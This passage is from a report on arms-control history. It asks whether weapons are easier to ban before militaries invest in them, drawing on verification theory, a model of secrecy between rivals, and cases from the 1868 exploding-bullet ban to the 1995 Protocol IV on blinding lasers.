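| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
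|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles, as with long-range ballistic missiles | Inspections are risky, but states need fewer of them, as with warships and aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | States need close inspections and can usually tolerate them, as with nuclear technology | The "dead zone": states need close inspections and can't accept them, as with drones, cyber weapons and space technology |

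The results largely fitted the theory. States reached agreements in the other three zones, sometimes with difficulty, but failed to reach them on almost every technology in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe set aside politics and the balance of power, and did not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. They rated the technologies themselves from case studies, so other researchers might place some differently.

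This suggests another way a ban can become harder with time. People tend to find more uses for a technology as it matures, so investment by farmers, airlines or telephone companies may put a weapon in the dead zone even if no general or arms manufacturer lobbies for it.

Space weapons became harder to limit as satellites came into wider use. In the early space age, satellites did a few specialised jobs, mainly surveillance and science, and in 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and other states agreed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. Armed forces and businesses later came to rely on satellites for many more purposes. Anti-satellite weapons also became hard to tell from peaceful spacecraft, since a net that clears debris could also catch a working satellite. An inspector who got close enough to tell the difference might learn how to attack the other side's satellites.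 From the 1970s on, the superpowers failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons.

The comparison is imperfect because the 1967 treaty and the later talks covered different weapons, and neither superpower gave up much by agreeing not to station nuclear weapons in orbit. The superpowers also showed restraint even though the talks failed. Scharre and Lamberth count anti-satellite weapons as a success because both superpowers demonstrated the capability and then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s without a treaty. Several countries have since blown up satellites in tests, and in 2022 the United States pledged to stop destructive tests of missiles launched directly at satellites. Being in the dead zone may prevent written agreements more reliably than restraint.

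Vaynman and Volpe's list also doesn't allow a direct comparison of early and late bans, because it contains only technologies that states have used operationally. A ban that stopped a weapon before anyone fielded it could therefore be missing from the data. Environmental weapons, for example, are not among the 24 technologies listed.

### Why the leading state waits

Governments rarely try to ban a weapon early, even though early bans seem to do about as well as late ones. Canfil, in a paper on anticipatory control last revised in May 2026, attributes the lack of early attempts to secrecy. A state that is ahead in a technology hides its work so that others can't copy it, but secrecy also makes it hard for either side to judge who is ahead and by how much. By the time the leader finds out that a rival is catching up quickly, the weapon is usually emerging or already deployed, and the leader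 is stuck in a competition that it can't win.

Suppose, as an example with invented numbers, that a state gains 2 points for each year it alone has a new weapon and loses 10 points once a rival has it too. A ban at the start is worth 0 points to that state.

- With a ten-year lead, building the weapon is worth 20 − 10 = +10, so the leader should build it.
- With a two-year lead, building it is worth 4 − 10 = −6, so the leader should prefer a ban.

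The leader doesn't know how long its lead will last. It should prefer the ban only if it thinks the chance of a short lead is above 62.5%, where the expected gain and loss cancel out. Few governments that have just made a breakthrough are that pessimistic. If the rival tests its own weapon two years later, the leader learns it should have asked for a ban, but by then both sides have a working weapon to give up.

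In Canfil's model, a government could understand a weapon perfectly and still wait too long because it doesn't know how far its rival has progressed. In the Collingridge dilemma, by contrast, people don't know early on what a technology will do. A national board of scientists that assessed new weapons would not solve the problem in Canfil's model unless it could also find out what foreign laboratories were doing. The leading country could offer to exchange information, but that might reveal to its rival what it was trying to hide.

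In a seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center on an earlier version of the theory, Canfil put more emphasis on the advice leaders receive. Leaders who don't understand a new technology get conflicting advice from factions that have their own bureaucratic reasons to speed it up or slow it down. The advice converges as the technology gets closer, but by then an adversary may have learned what the weapon can do and lost interest in negotiating. Canfil then described anticipatory bans as "far more common" than even supporters of arms control had suggested, whereas in the 2026 version they are the exception. Both descriptions can be true if early bans are a minority, but a larger one than people assumed.

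Canfil tests the current theory on original data on anticipatory agreements since 1850 and on two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems.

The United States used weather modification in war before states agreed to ban it. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. In 1972, according to Scharre and Lamberth, the US government renounced hostile use of the environment, and the Senate called for an international treaty. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 bans hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Armed forces have not built such weapons since. The threshold leaves small-scale rainmaking outside the ban, so states mostly gave up a capability they did not yet have.

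The weather treaty is also hard for Vaynman and Volpe's theory to explain. A plane that seeds clouds for farmers looks much like a plane that seeds them over an enemy's roads, and the treaty has no inspection system, though a party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. The earlier version of Canfil's paper reported that states sometimes ban a technology in advance even when they can't verify compliance or tell military uses from civilian ones, because their own officials have come to doubt that the weapon is worth having. That finding makes the weather treaty look more like another case of low expected utility than a success of good timing.

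Deep-sea launch systems would have fired missiles from the ocean floor, where the Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids states to place nuclear weapons beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to clear the seabed of all military equipment, but the United States insisted on banning only weapons of mass destruction, because a complete ban would have covered the underwater surveillance sensors it considered essential to its defence. The United States was willing to give up launchers it didn't depend on but not the sensors, as the theory of entrenchment would predict. However, the sensors were also more useful to the United States than the launchers, so the theory that states more readily ban weapons of low utility would predict the same result.

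### A larger set of treaties

The largest of these collections is a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) uses it to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties check on each other. At the highest level, an independent body has the right to inspect. Below that, states report on themselves, and below that, they can only raise concerns with each other. The lowest level, which has no oversight, is the most common and covers nearly 40% of the agreements. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

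Wan and colleagues also argue that states should act on military AI before it is so embedded in doctrine that no state would accept restrictions. Their data do not test this claim about timing, because they sorted agreements by type of oversight, not by how far the weapon had spread, and their database leaves out agreements that states never reached. A treaty can also work without oversight. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets has no inspectors, and armies have mostly kept to it.

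If anything, Wan and colleagues' history of verification is evidence against the idea that weapons are easier to ban before states invest in them. The strongest inspection systems came with agreements such as the 1987 missile treaty and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which covered weapons that states had already built in large numbers. They conclude that the most durable systems appeared when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating. Rivals often reach that point only after they have invested heavily.

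### What the counts cannot show

The timing claim is mainly about how easily states agree to a ban, but Scharre and Lamberth mainly judge whether states kept to it. They count the 1899 ban on gas shells as a failure because armies used gas in the First World War, but it was a success as a test of whether an early ban is easy to adopt. Among their nineteen entries, only the submarine proposals were never adopted, which is far too few failures to compare early and late attempts. Researchers would have to look for other failed proposals in the records of conferences. Scharre and Lamberth list 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control, and not all of those meetings produced agreements.

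The cases also influence one another. Scharre and Lamberth think that the landmine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible, and that old taboos against poison helped the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons. Nineteen bans therefore provide less evidence than nineteen independent cases would. Bans can also change how people see the weapon. Crootof notes that military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, rather than because a treaty forbids them. A researcher who reads those manuals today might conclude that the weapon's nature made the ban easy, when the ban itself helped create the view that the weapon is indiscriminate.

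The date of a ban separates successes from failures better than the weapon's stage of development or its usefulness. With the missile treaty again counted as a success, 3 of the 6 bans attempted before 1945 succeeded, as did all 13 later ones, whether they came early or late in the weapon's development. The early bans that failed did so in the First World War, and no ban adopted since 1945 has been tested by a war between great powers. That may explain the later bans' better record, though governments may also have become better at writing bans.

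## Early bans: explosive bullets, air bombardment, gas shells and remote regions

Russian tsars called the two conferences that produced the oldest bans in this section, at St Petersburg in 1868 and at The Hague in 1899. The delegates banned exploding bullets, bombs dropped from balloons, gas-filled shells and expanding bullets. Armies had spent little on exploding bullets and almost nothing on balloon bombs or gas shells. But Britain was making expanding bullets in its own arsenals and had used them in war, so that ban shows what can happen when one country has already invested in a weapon.

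### Exploding bullets

Hunters had shot big game with exploding bullets since the 1820s. In 1863 the Russian army introduced one that let a sniper blow up an ammunition wagon, and Prussia, Austria, Switzerland and Bavaria developed their own. The bullet, a hollow shell with a small charge inside, fitted ordinary rifles, so any army could have adopted it quickly, and the inventor of the British version thought universal use was inevitable. But armies had committed very little to it by 1868. Russia issued ten per soldier and restricted what soldiers could fire them at.

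By 1867 Russia had a version of the explosive bullet that would also explode in flesh, and its government feared that soldiers in the heat of battle would fire it at men and horses. The tsar proposed a ban in spring 1868. In *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, Abbenhuis (2026) reports an argument from the time that no soldier would willingly go to war if armies used such weapons.

Prussia then asked for a wider discussion of new weapons, perhaps to defeat the plan, and Britain nearly stayed away. British officials didn't much mind losing the exploding bullet, but they objected to a general rule on new technology because their small army relied on inventions to make up for its size. Russia would have liked to keep the bullet for use against wagons, but nobody could be sure that a soldier under attack would use it only on wagons. The delegates therefore banned all explosive projectiles under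 400 grams, a weight that separated bullets from artillery shells. At Britain's insistence, the ban bound its parties only in wars with each other, which left European armies free to fire exploding bullets at Asians and Africans.

There were accusations of violations during the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, but no army adopted the explosive bullet for general use. Thirty years later Major General John Ardagh, Britain's director of military intelligence, said the ban had lasted because the bullet had never become integral to tactics. He added that such agreements could succeed only if they did not change who won the war. Ardagh thus gave both explanations for the ban's success, that it came early and that the weapon mattered little.

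A failed proposal from 1874 separates the two explanations better. Sweden suggested at a conference in Brussels that the 1868 ban be extended to soft lead bullets, which tend to flatten when they hit flesh. The Prussian delegate replied that most continental armies used soft lead and that changing to hard lead would be too expensive. This is unusually direct evidence of entrenchment, because he objected to the cost of switching rather than to losing a better bullet.

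### Bombs from balloons

Tsar Nicholas II called the Hague conference partly to save money. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, puts Russian military spending at about 4.4% of net national product, when Germany and Austria-Hungary had just acquired quick-firing artillery that Russia could hardly afford to match. The Russian war minister had first suggested a private deal with Austria-Hungary to postpone the expense. The conference failed to agree on any broad limit on budgets, troops or technology, but it adopted three narrow declarations, on balloons, gas shells and expanding bullets.

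Armies had used balloons on a small scale and could not aim bombs from them accurately, so they gave up very little under a ban on dropping explosives. The delegates still limited the ban to five years because they expected steerable airships soon and wanted to reconsider it. *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, held in the International Committee of the Red Cross's treaty database, also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", which would have included aeroplanes, though they did not yet exist.

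The ban expired in September 1905. China had ratified it in November 1904, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Verdragenbank, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*), and so was bound for less than ten months.

Belgium proposed renewing the ban on air bombardment at the second Hague conference in 1907. Papers Past's *Peace Conference*, a cable in the New Zealand press, reports that thirty delegations voted in favour in committee, though Germany only if everybody else agreed. Five voted against, including France and Russia, and nine abstained. Lord Reay, a British delegate, argued that the earth and the sea gave armies enough room to fight in.

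The conference adopted the renewal, but lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* records that Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. Austria-Hungary signed but never ratified, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join. The new ban was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so the ban is still formally in force.

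An Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. By the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

Most of the great powers accepted a ban on air bombardment in 1899 and refused nearly the same ban in 1907. The lawyer Arthur Kuhn, writing in 1910, attributed the change to the progress that France, Germany and Italy had each made in aeronautics. That fits the claim that weapons are easier to ban before militaries and industries invest in them. But airships had also become much more promising weapons by 1907, so investment and expected usefulness had risen together. Kuhn's explanation also leaves out Russia, which had put the ban on the agenda in 1899 and voted against it in 1907.

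### Gas shells

In 1899 gas shells were only an idea, and no factory or regiment depended on them. If weapons are easier to ban before militaries and industries invest in them, gas shells should have been the easiest to ban.

The American delegate, the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that a ban was premature because the shells did not exist yet, so nobody could show that they were inhumane or needlessly cruel. The other delegates still banned projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. They had no proof, as Mahan said, but they correctly guessed what gas would do to people.

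The ban failed in the first big war that followed. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards the enemy. Scharre and Lamberth describe this as a loophole the delegates had left open, because cylinders are not projectiles. The words "sole object" created another loophole, because a shell that also scattered metal fragments could carry gas without technically breaking the rule.

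Better drafting might not have helped much, because both sides were soon firing large numbers of gas shells, including shells that the declaration clearly covered. Getting delegates to sign had been easy when nobody owned the weapon, but the declaration did very little to restrain armies once they were stuck in trenches and thought gas might get them out.

### Expanding bullets

In the 1890s, British troops had a new rifle that fired a small bullet in a hard nickel casing. Veterans of an 1895 campaign in Chitral, on the north-west frontier of India, complained that the bullet did not stop a charging man. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a version with the soft lead tip bare, so the bullet spread out on impact. British forces used these "dum-dum" bullets in India and Sudan, and factories in England made similar ones.

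The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the issue of expanding bullets at The Hague after heavy newspaper coverage of the wounds they caused. The tsar's programme for the conference had not included them. Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth, in *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, call the ban largely the product of a media spectacle about British colonial warfare. Some of the evidence was poor. For example, a German surgeon's widely quoted experiments had used soft-nosed hunting ammunition, not dum-dum bullets.

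Ardagh, now a British delegate, told the conference that a "civilised" soldier lies down when a bullet hits him, while a "savage" keeps coming. The argument was poorly received, and it was probably not Britain's real reason for opposing the ban. The declaration, like the 1868 ban, would bind its parties only when they fought each other, so Britain could have signed it and kept firing dum-dums in its colonies. Its refusal makes much more sense if the army wanted expanding bullets for a European war, and Ardagh's papers confirm that this was why Britain refused.

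Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban, and they could not block it because the conference decided by vote. The conference made each declaration a separate treaty so that Britain's objections to one would not keep the others from being adopted.

The Boer War began a few months later, and Britain went back to the ordinary jacketed bullet. In 1907 it accepted the ban. The government worried about its reputation and wanted to appear in favour of arms control, although some officers still feared meeting an enemy with more powerful bullets. In the First World War the two sides accused each other of using dum-dums, and Abbenhuis reproduces a German propaganda postcard accusing the French. The ban changed what armies fired at each other, but hunters and police forces widely adopted expanding bullets. The United States still does not accept that these bullets are unlawful in themselves.

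This is an early counterexample to the timing claim. Britain had made expanding bullets, used them, defended them in public and thought them useful, but gave them up within eight years. The counterexample is limited because Britain hardly depended on these bullets. The same rifles fired both kinds, so the army lost no guns, units or war plans by switching back.

The comparison with Brussels gives the timing claim more support. In 1874 most continental armies used bullets that flattened, and a proposed rule against them failed. By 1899 those armies had switched to small jacketed bullets for reasons of their own, so they could ban flattening bullets and give up almost nothing. The weapon was older by then, but fewer states depended on it. Whether states adopt a ban may depend more on how many of them have invested in the weapon than on its age.

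### Antarctica, space and the seabed

During the Cold War, states agreed to keep certain weapons out of places where nobody had yet put them. They could do so without scrapping any weapons, because none of the treaties restricted the military activity already going on there.

| Treaty | What states gave up | What they went on doing |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests | Using military ships, aircraft and crews to support scientific stations |
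| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit; bases and weapons tests on the Moon | Flying spy satellites, and planning to send ballistic missiles through space |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed beyond a coastal zone | Patrolling in submarines that carried nuclear missiles |

No admiral or contractor had a launcher on the ocean floor to protect from a ban, and the superpowers had better weapons for the same purpose. A missile in a silo could reach its target in about half an hour without waiting in orbit, and a submarine could hide and move, unlike a launcher on the seabed. Besides low military value, Scharre and Lamberth point to the need for a clear line. They add that such agreements are easier when few countries need to cooperate, as was true of space and the deep sea in the 1960s.

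The nearest thing to a test of the Outer Space Treaty came in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union developed a missile that would put a nuclear warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had gone once around the Earth. The US government decided that this did not violate the treaty, since the warhead would not complete an orbit. The Soviet Union saw a use for part of an orbit and built the weapon while keeping to the letter of the treaty, much as Germany had done with gas cylinders.

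The three treaties therefore mostly show that states will give up what they don't want. Early timing may have helped in a smaller way, by stopping any military service from starting a programme it would later have defended, though this effect is hard to see in the record.

### When usefulness helps a ban

So far, usefulness has appeared mainly as an obstacle to bans, but states can also support an early ban because they expect a weapon to be useful. A state that expects to fall behind has good reason to want the weapon banned for everyone, and the more powerful the weapon looks, the stronger that reason becomes.

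Russia had this motive in 1899, when it could not afford the next round of artillery, and it may have had it in 1868 too. Some British commentators thought that the other powers at The Hague had voted against the dum-dum simply to take a good weapon away from Britain. Britain changed sides on air bombardment. It refused to ratify the balloon ban in 1899, when at least one senior British soldier wanted to try dropping bombs from balloons. By 1907 it feared that aircraft would threaten its supremacy at sea, and it supported renewing the ban. The low-utility explanation cannot easily account for this change, because Britain became keener on a ban as its estimate of the weapon rose.

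This kind of support comes from governments that are behind, and their votes for a treaty can't make the government that is ahead hold back. Britain stayed out of the bullet ban in 1899, and France and Germany stayed out of the balloon ban in 1907. Britain eventually joined the bullet ban, but France and Germany never joined the balloon ban. The most likely reason is that a slightly less powerful bullet was not going to lose Britain a war, while giving up aircraft might have lost one for France or Germany.

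Governments also have to guess how useful a weapon will be, and they may guess wrong. In 1907, Britain did not see that aircraft could help its navy as well as threaten it. Supporters of a ban can take advantage of such mistakes until governments recognize them.

### What failed rules leave behind

Another argument for acting early accepts that many early bans will fail. Lawyers and diplomats build new rules out of old ones, so even a broken rule gives the next campaign some wording and an argument. This is especially valuable when the new weapon has no victims yet, because campaigners can compare it to something that people already condemn. (In the 1990s, opponents of blinding lasers compared them to the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918.)

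The history of bullets supports this argument fairly well. In 1898 members of the British Parliament asked whether the dum-dum bullet broke the 1868 ban. The government could answer that the bullet didn't explode, but it struggled to explain how the bullet fitted the spirit of an agreement Britain had signed. At The Hague the following year, the president of the commission handling the question pointed out that the proposed ban resembled language Britain had approved in 1868. A narrow rule about a minor weapon had become an awkward precedent for Britain, which wanted a more important weapon. The balloon declaration also opens, in the ICRC text, with a tribute to the sentiments of the 1868 St Petersburg declaration.

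Air bombardment is a much harder test, though the early rules had some lasting effect. In 1907, when delegates could not agree on a permanent ban, they added the words "by whatever means" to the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns. According to lagen.nu, this was meant to cover attack from the air. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France felt it had to explain that the factories were making poison gas. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules against bombing civilians to terrorise them. No government adopted the draft, but the League of Nations cited it when condemning the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court relied on it in 1963 in a case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States did not agree on detailed rules for attacks from the air until 1977.

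That is 78 years after the first declaration, and dozens of cities were destroyed in between. Control also became harder as aviation grew. Ford (2021), in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, describes talks in 1926–27 at which delegates could not agree on how to measure air power. Some wanted to count engine horsepower, others the load that aircraft could lift or the number of personnel, and each government preferred the measure that suited its own air force. They also worried that a country with a large civil fleet could convert it into bombers, a problem that delegates at The Hague in 1899 did not face. The same worry helped to defeat an American proposal in the early 1930s to abolish bombers.

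It is also doubtful how much the old rules restrained anyone. Several governments promised at the start of the Second World War not to bomb civilians, which seems to reflect the 1923 draft. But according to Scharre and Lamberth, Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation, not because of any legal rule.

The most durable part of the early law was the rule against attacking undefended towns, which limited targets and already applied to artillery. The ban on a new weapon expired or went unsigned. Perhaps the 1977 rules would have been much the same without the 1899 discussion of balloons. The argument that early failures led to later rules is also difficult to disprove, because almost any later rule can be counted as a delayed success. Early rules can also do harm. The 1899 declaration on gas shells gave Germany a legal excuse for using gas cylinders,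 which a broader ban on poison would not have done.

Timing bans more carefully might avoid some of these failures. At an Oxford University seminar, the researcher Neil Renic distinguished rules made before a weapon's first use, while its use is still uncommon, and after long and wide use. In *New Blog post*, Renic argues that the best opportunity to control autonomous weapons is likely to come at "viability", when people expect a battle-ready version soon. The danger then seems real, but armies do not yet rely on the weapon.

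Exploding bullets fit this advice well, since Russia proposed banning them within about a year of having a version that worked against people. Gas shells in 1899 were too far from use for anyone to know what they were giving up by banning them. The 1907 vote on air bombardment came close to the ideal time by this standard, because usable airships were arriving and no one had yet fought a bombing campaign. But that was when France and Germany decided they wanted to keep the option.

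## Blinding lasers: a ban on the eve of production

On 13 October 1995, states meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Six weeks earlier, the US Army had ordered the first production batch of a rifle-mounted laser that could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet away. The timing is close to what Renic recommends, since a usable weapon was about to arrive but no army relied on it yet. Campaigners often cite this ban as proof that acting early works.

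### Twenty years of laser programmes

Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) identified ten American programmes, most of them unknown to the public and most of Congress. The military described all ten as ways to disable binoculars, gun sights and other sensors, but they could apparently also blind the people using them.

| Programme | Developer | Form | Stage by 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
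| Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) | Lockheed Sanders | Mounted on a rifle, 42 pounds | First production contract |
| Stingray | Martin Marietta | Mounted on an armoured vehicle | Two prototypes went to the Gulf War, unused; $68.4 million trial ending |
| Outrider | Martin Marietta | Stingray's laser on a light vehicle | Prototype |
| Dazer | Allied-Signal | Portable, like a rifle | A few in the hands of special forces |
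| Saber 203 | Air Force laboratory | Fits a grenade launcher | Marines took it to Somalia |
| Cobra | McDonnell-Douglas | Portable, like a rifle | Prototype, maker seeking a sponsor |
| Perseus | Los Alamos laboratory | Grenade that gives off a flash | Officially ended in 1992 |
| Coronet Prince | Westinghouse | Pod for aircraft | Ended in 1991 |
| Cameo Bluejay | Lockheed Sanders | Mounted on a helicopter | Ended in 1989 |
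| Compass Hammer | Unknown | Secret Air Force system | Unknown |

Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (September 1995) added six laboratory programmes and cited estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing. That is roughly $20 million a year over about twenty years. Spending on the LCMS was about to rise sharply. The Army's first contract was for 50 weapons and 25 training units at $16.8 million, and the Army wanted about 2,500 weapons in a $275 million programme.

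China had gone further in marketing blinding lasers. In spring 1995 the state arms company Norinco showed its ZM-87 "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco advertised in its sales leaflet that the device could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, and claimed that it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres. Human Rights Watch also listed reported programmes in Russia, Ukraine, France, Britain, Israel and Germany.

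Still, as far as Human Rights Watch could tell, no country had started full-scale production or equipped its units with these weapons in significant numbers. In July 1995 the US Army acknowledged that it had not yet developed tactics or doctrine for them. Contractors and programme offices stood to lose from a ban, but no armed service had built its plans around the weapons.

Nobody is known to have used a purpose-built blinding weapon in battle, but the common description of the ban as coming before any use in war is only roughly true. US military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq War, possibly because tank crews had aimed their rangefinders at people. British warships carried a laser for dazzling pilots in the early 1980s.

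### From science fiction to a sales leaflet

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. The proposal failed. Doswald-Beck, who worked on the issue as a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in such lasers objected and that most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. Sweden took the idea to the United Nations in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

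These failures gave opponents a legal argument. In a 1988 opinion, available as the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, US Army lawyers took the lack of support for Sweden's proposals as a sign that using lasers against people was lawful, reasoning that nobody would need a new rule if it were already illegal. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) recounts that they also argued that a laser injury was more humane than injuries from comparable weapons, and that many ordinary war wounds last beyond the war. A failed early proposal can therefore leave the next campaign worse off, at least for a while.

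The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts examined how the lasers worked, what they did to the eye and how blindness compared with other war wounds. The comparison mattered because opponents of a ban kept saying it was better to be blinded than killed. Most participants in the final meeting, including officials from 22 countries, favoured adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

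They got their chance in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the convention, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden pressed hard to leave room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 24 other countries had joined Sweden in supporting a laser ban, and only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. The conference was likely to require consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the protocol.

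Doswald-Beck thinks the news from Norinco and the US Army that spring helped the campaign, despite looking like a setback, because government ministries could no longer assume that such weapons were far in the future.

This history fits poorly with the simplest form of the timing claim. Companies and armies had invested more by 1995 than in 1986, yet the 1995 proposal succeeded where the 1986 one had failed, partly because the investment had become visible. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the Cold War had ended in between, and with it much of the American worry about Soviet laser weapons.

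### The Pentagon's reversal

Human Rights Watch published its list of programmes in May 1995. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind people. The military also had doubts. Arkin reports that Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, the American commander in Somalia, had forbidden his troops to dazzle people with the experimental lasers they had brought.

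The Army signed the LCMS production contract on 31 August. The next day Perry announced that the Defense Department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that officials had worded it to protect every existing American programme, including the LCMS. Army lawyers had concluded in 1994 that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not cover the LCMS, because its main purpose was to disrupt optical devices.

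But on 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the LCMS. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported that the Army had spent $23 million on it and planned to spend another $17 million. A Pentagon spokesman said the weapon had little real value and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier wearing it could carry nothing else.

Before the conference, China had not said whether it would support a ban, but it agreed to negotiate. The chairman set aside only four half-day sessions for lasers. The talks on landmines broke down, and the laser protocol was the conference's one success.

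### What Protocol IV forbids

Protocol IV forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is the weapon's only purpose in combat or one of several. The ban covers blinding of the naked eye and of eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. States also may not transfer such weapons to anyone and must take feasible precautions against blinding people with their other lasers.

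The negotiators argued at length over the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The United States said that a weapon was covered even if blinding was only one of its functions, and the ICRC persuaded the delegates to write that into the text.

The protocol leaves a great deal alone. A party may still:

- use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, even if they blind someone incidentally
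- fire lasers at enemy optical equipment
- dazzle people temporarily
- kill people with lasers
- develop, build and store the forbidden weapon

The ban's largest loophole is that it allows attacks on optical equipment. A laser aimed at binoculars does not damage them but can blind the person looking through them. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate and therefore still illegal, but Arkin reads the text as forbidding only attacks on the naked eye.

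Sweden, the ICRC and others had wanted to ban deliberate blinding itself, an approach based on the weapon's effect. Britain and the United States refused, saying that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the two countries should worry more about their own soldiers being blinded.

Ten states asked for a ban on production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, so the delegates dropped it. The protocol does not provide for inspections, and an Austrian proposal for parties to consult each other about problems also lapsed for lack of time.

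All this meant that militaries and companies had little to lose from the ban. Peters cites a Pentagon estimate that thirty countries used lasers for military purposes, including rangefinders and target designators. American tanks and attack helicopters depended on them. A ban on all dangerous lasers would have threatened nearly all of this equipment and the companies that made it. Protocol IV threatened only a small, experimental class of laser weapons, and even there a manufacturer could argue that its product was meant for use against sensors.

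### Why the ban succeeded

The protocol's narrow scope best explains why no state blocked it. The United States supplied much of the wording of the main article, which closely follows Perry's announcement. Negotiators added the exemption for optical equipment during the last informal talks, apparently to satisfy a few reluctant delegations.

The ban doesn't explain why the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, since the Army's lawyers thought the weapon could survive such a ban. Low military utility is a better explanation. Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers. Jan Lodal, a senior defence official, said that "whether legal or not, it seemed something that many people were uncomfortable with" and that it met no identifiable military requirement. The Gulf War had also shown how well ordinary American guns and guided weapons worked.

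The claim that the weapon was nearly useless should be treated with some caution. The Pentagon made it just as it was giving the weapon up. Human Rights Watch, which reached the same verdict after many interviews, was campaigning for the ban, and Arkin and Peters both worked on its laser research. Evidence from before the Pentagon's reversal is more mixed. Army studies in the early 1980s described laser weapons as "highly effective force multipliers", and the Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat. Specialists evidently wanted these weapons more than senior commanders did.

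American officials also had a selfish reason to want a ban. The Marine Corps warned that its troops risked permanent blindness whenever they looked towards an enemy through binoculars or laser rangefinders. An army with many optical devices and good alternatives to blinding lasers might gain little from them and lose a lot if poorer enemies bought them from Norinco. As with Britain's support for a ban on air bombardment in 1907, the weapon's usefulness to others helped the campaign for a ban.

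Substitutes made the decision somewhat easier. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, points out that lasers that only dazzle can often do the same job. But several experts doubted in 1995 that anyone could build a laser that dazzled at long range without blinding people closer to it, so the substitute might have caused some of the same injuries.

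Public revulsion also mattered, even without victims to provoke it. The ICRC's comparison with the gas casualties of 1918 helped people picture the harm, and veterans' and doctors' organisations joined the campaign. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* attributes the end of the LCMS to the public stigma of laser weapons. The revulsion probably had more effect because so few generals would defend the weapon.

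Early timing made the LCMS easier to stop. The Army planned to give three of the weapons to every infantry platoon. If it had already done so, Perry would have had to take equipment away from trained soldiers and find them a replacement. Because none had been fielded by October 1995, he only had to cancel one contract. It is doubtful, though, that early timing would have been enough if senior officers had badly wanted the weapon. The programmes had also lasted twenty years without producing a fielded system or a doctrine, which suggests some bureaucratic inertia, but it was weak enough for a determined defence secretary to overcome within weeks.

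### What states have done since

Peters recounts that in November 1995, soon after the ban, the Army interpreted the protocol in a legal memorandum as allowing soldiers to blind individual enemies, as long as they did not blind people en masse. Two members of Congress protested, and in May 1996 Perry rejected this interpretation. He added that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money developing weapons it could not use.

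The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had by then cancelled several programmes and appeared to be modifying others, including Saber 203 and a version of the LCMS, for use as dazzlers. Doswald-Beck saw signs in 1996 that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market.

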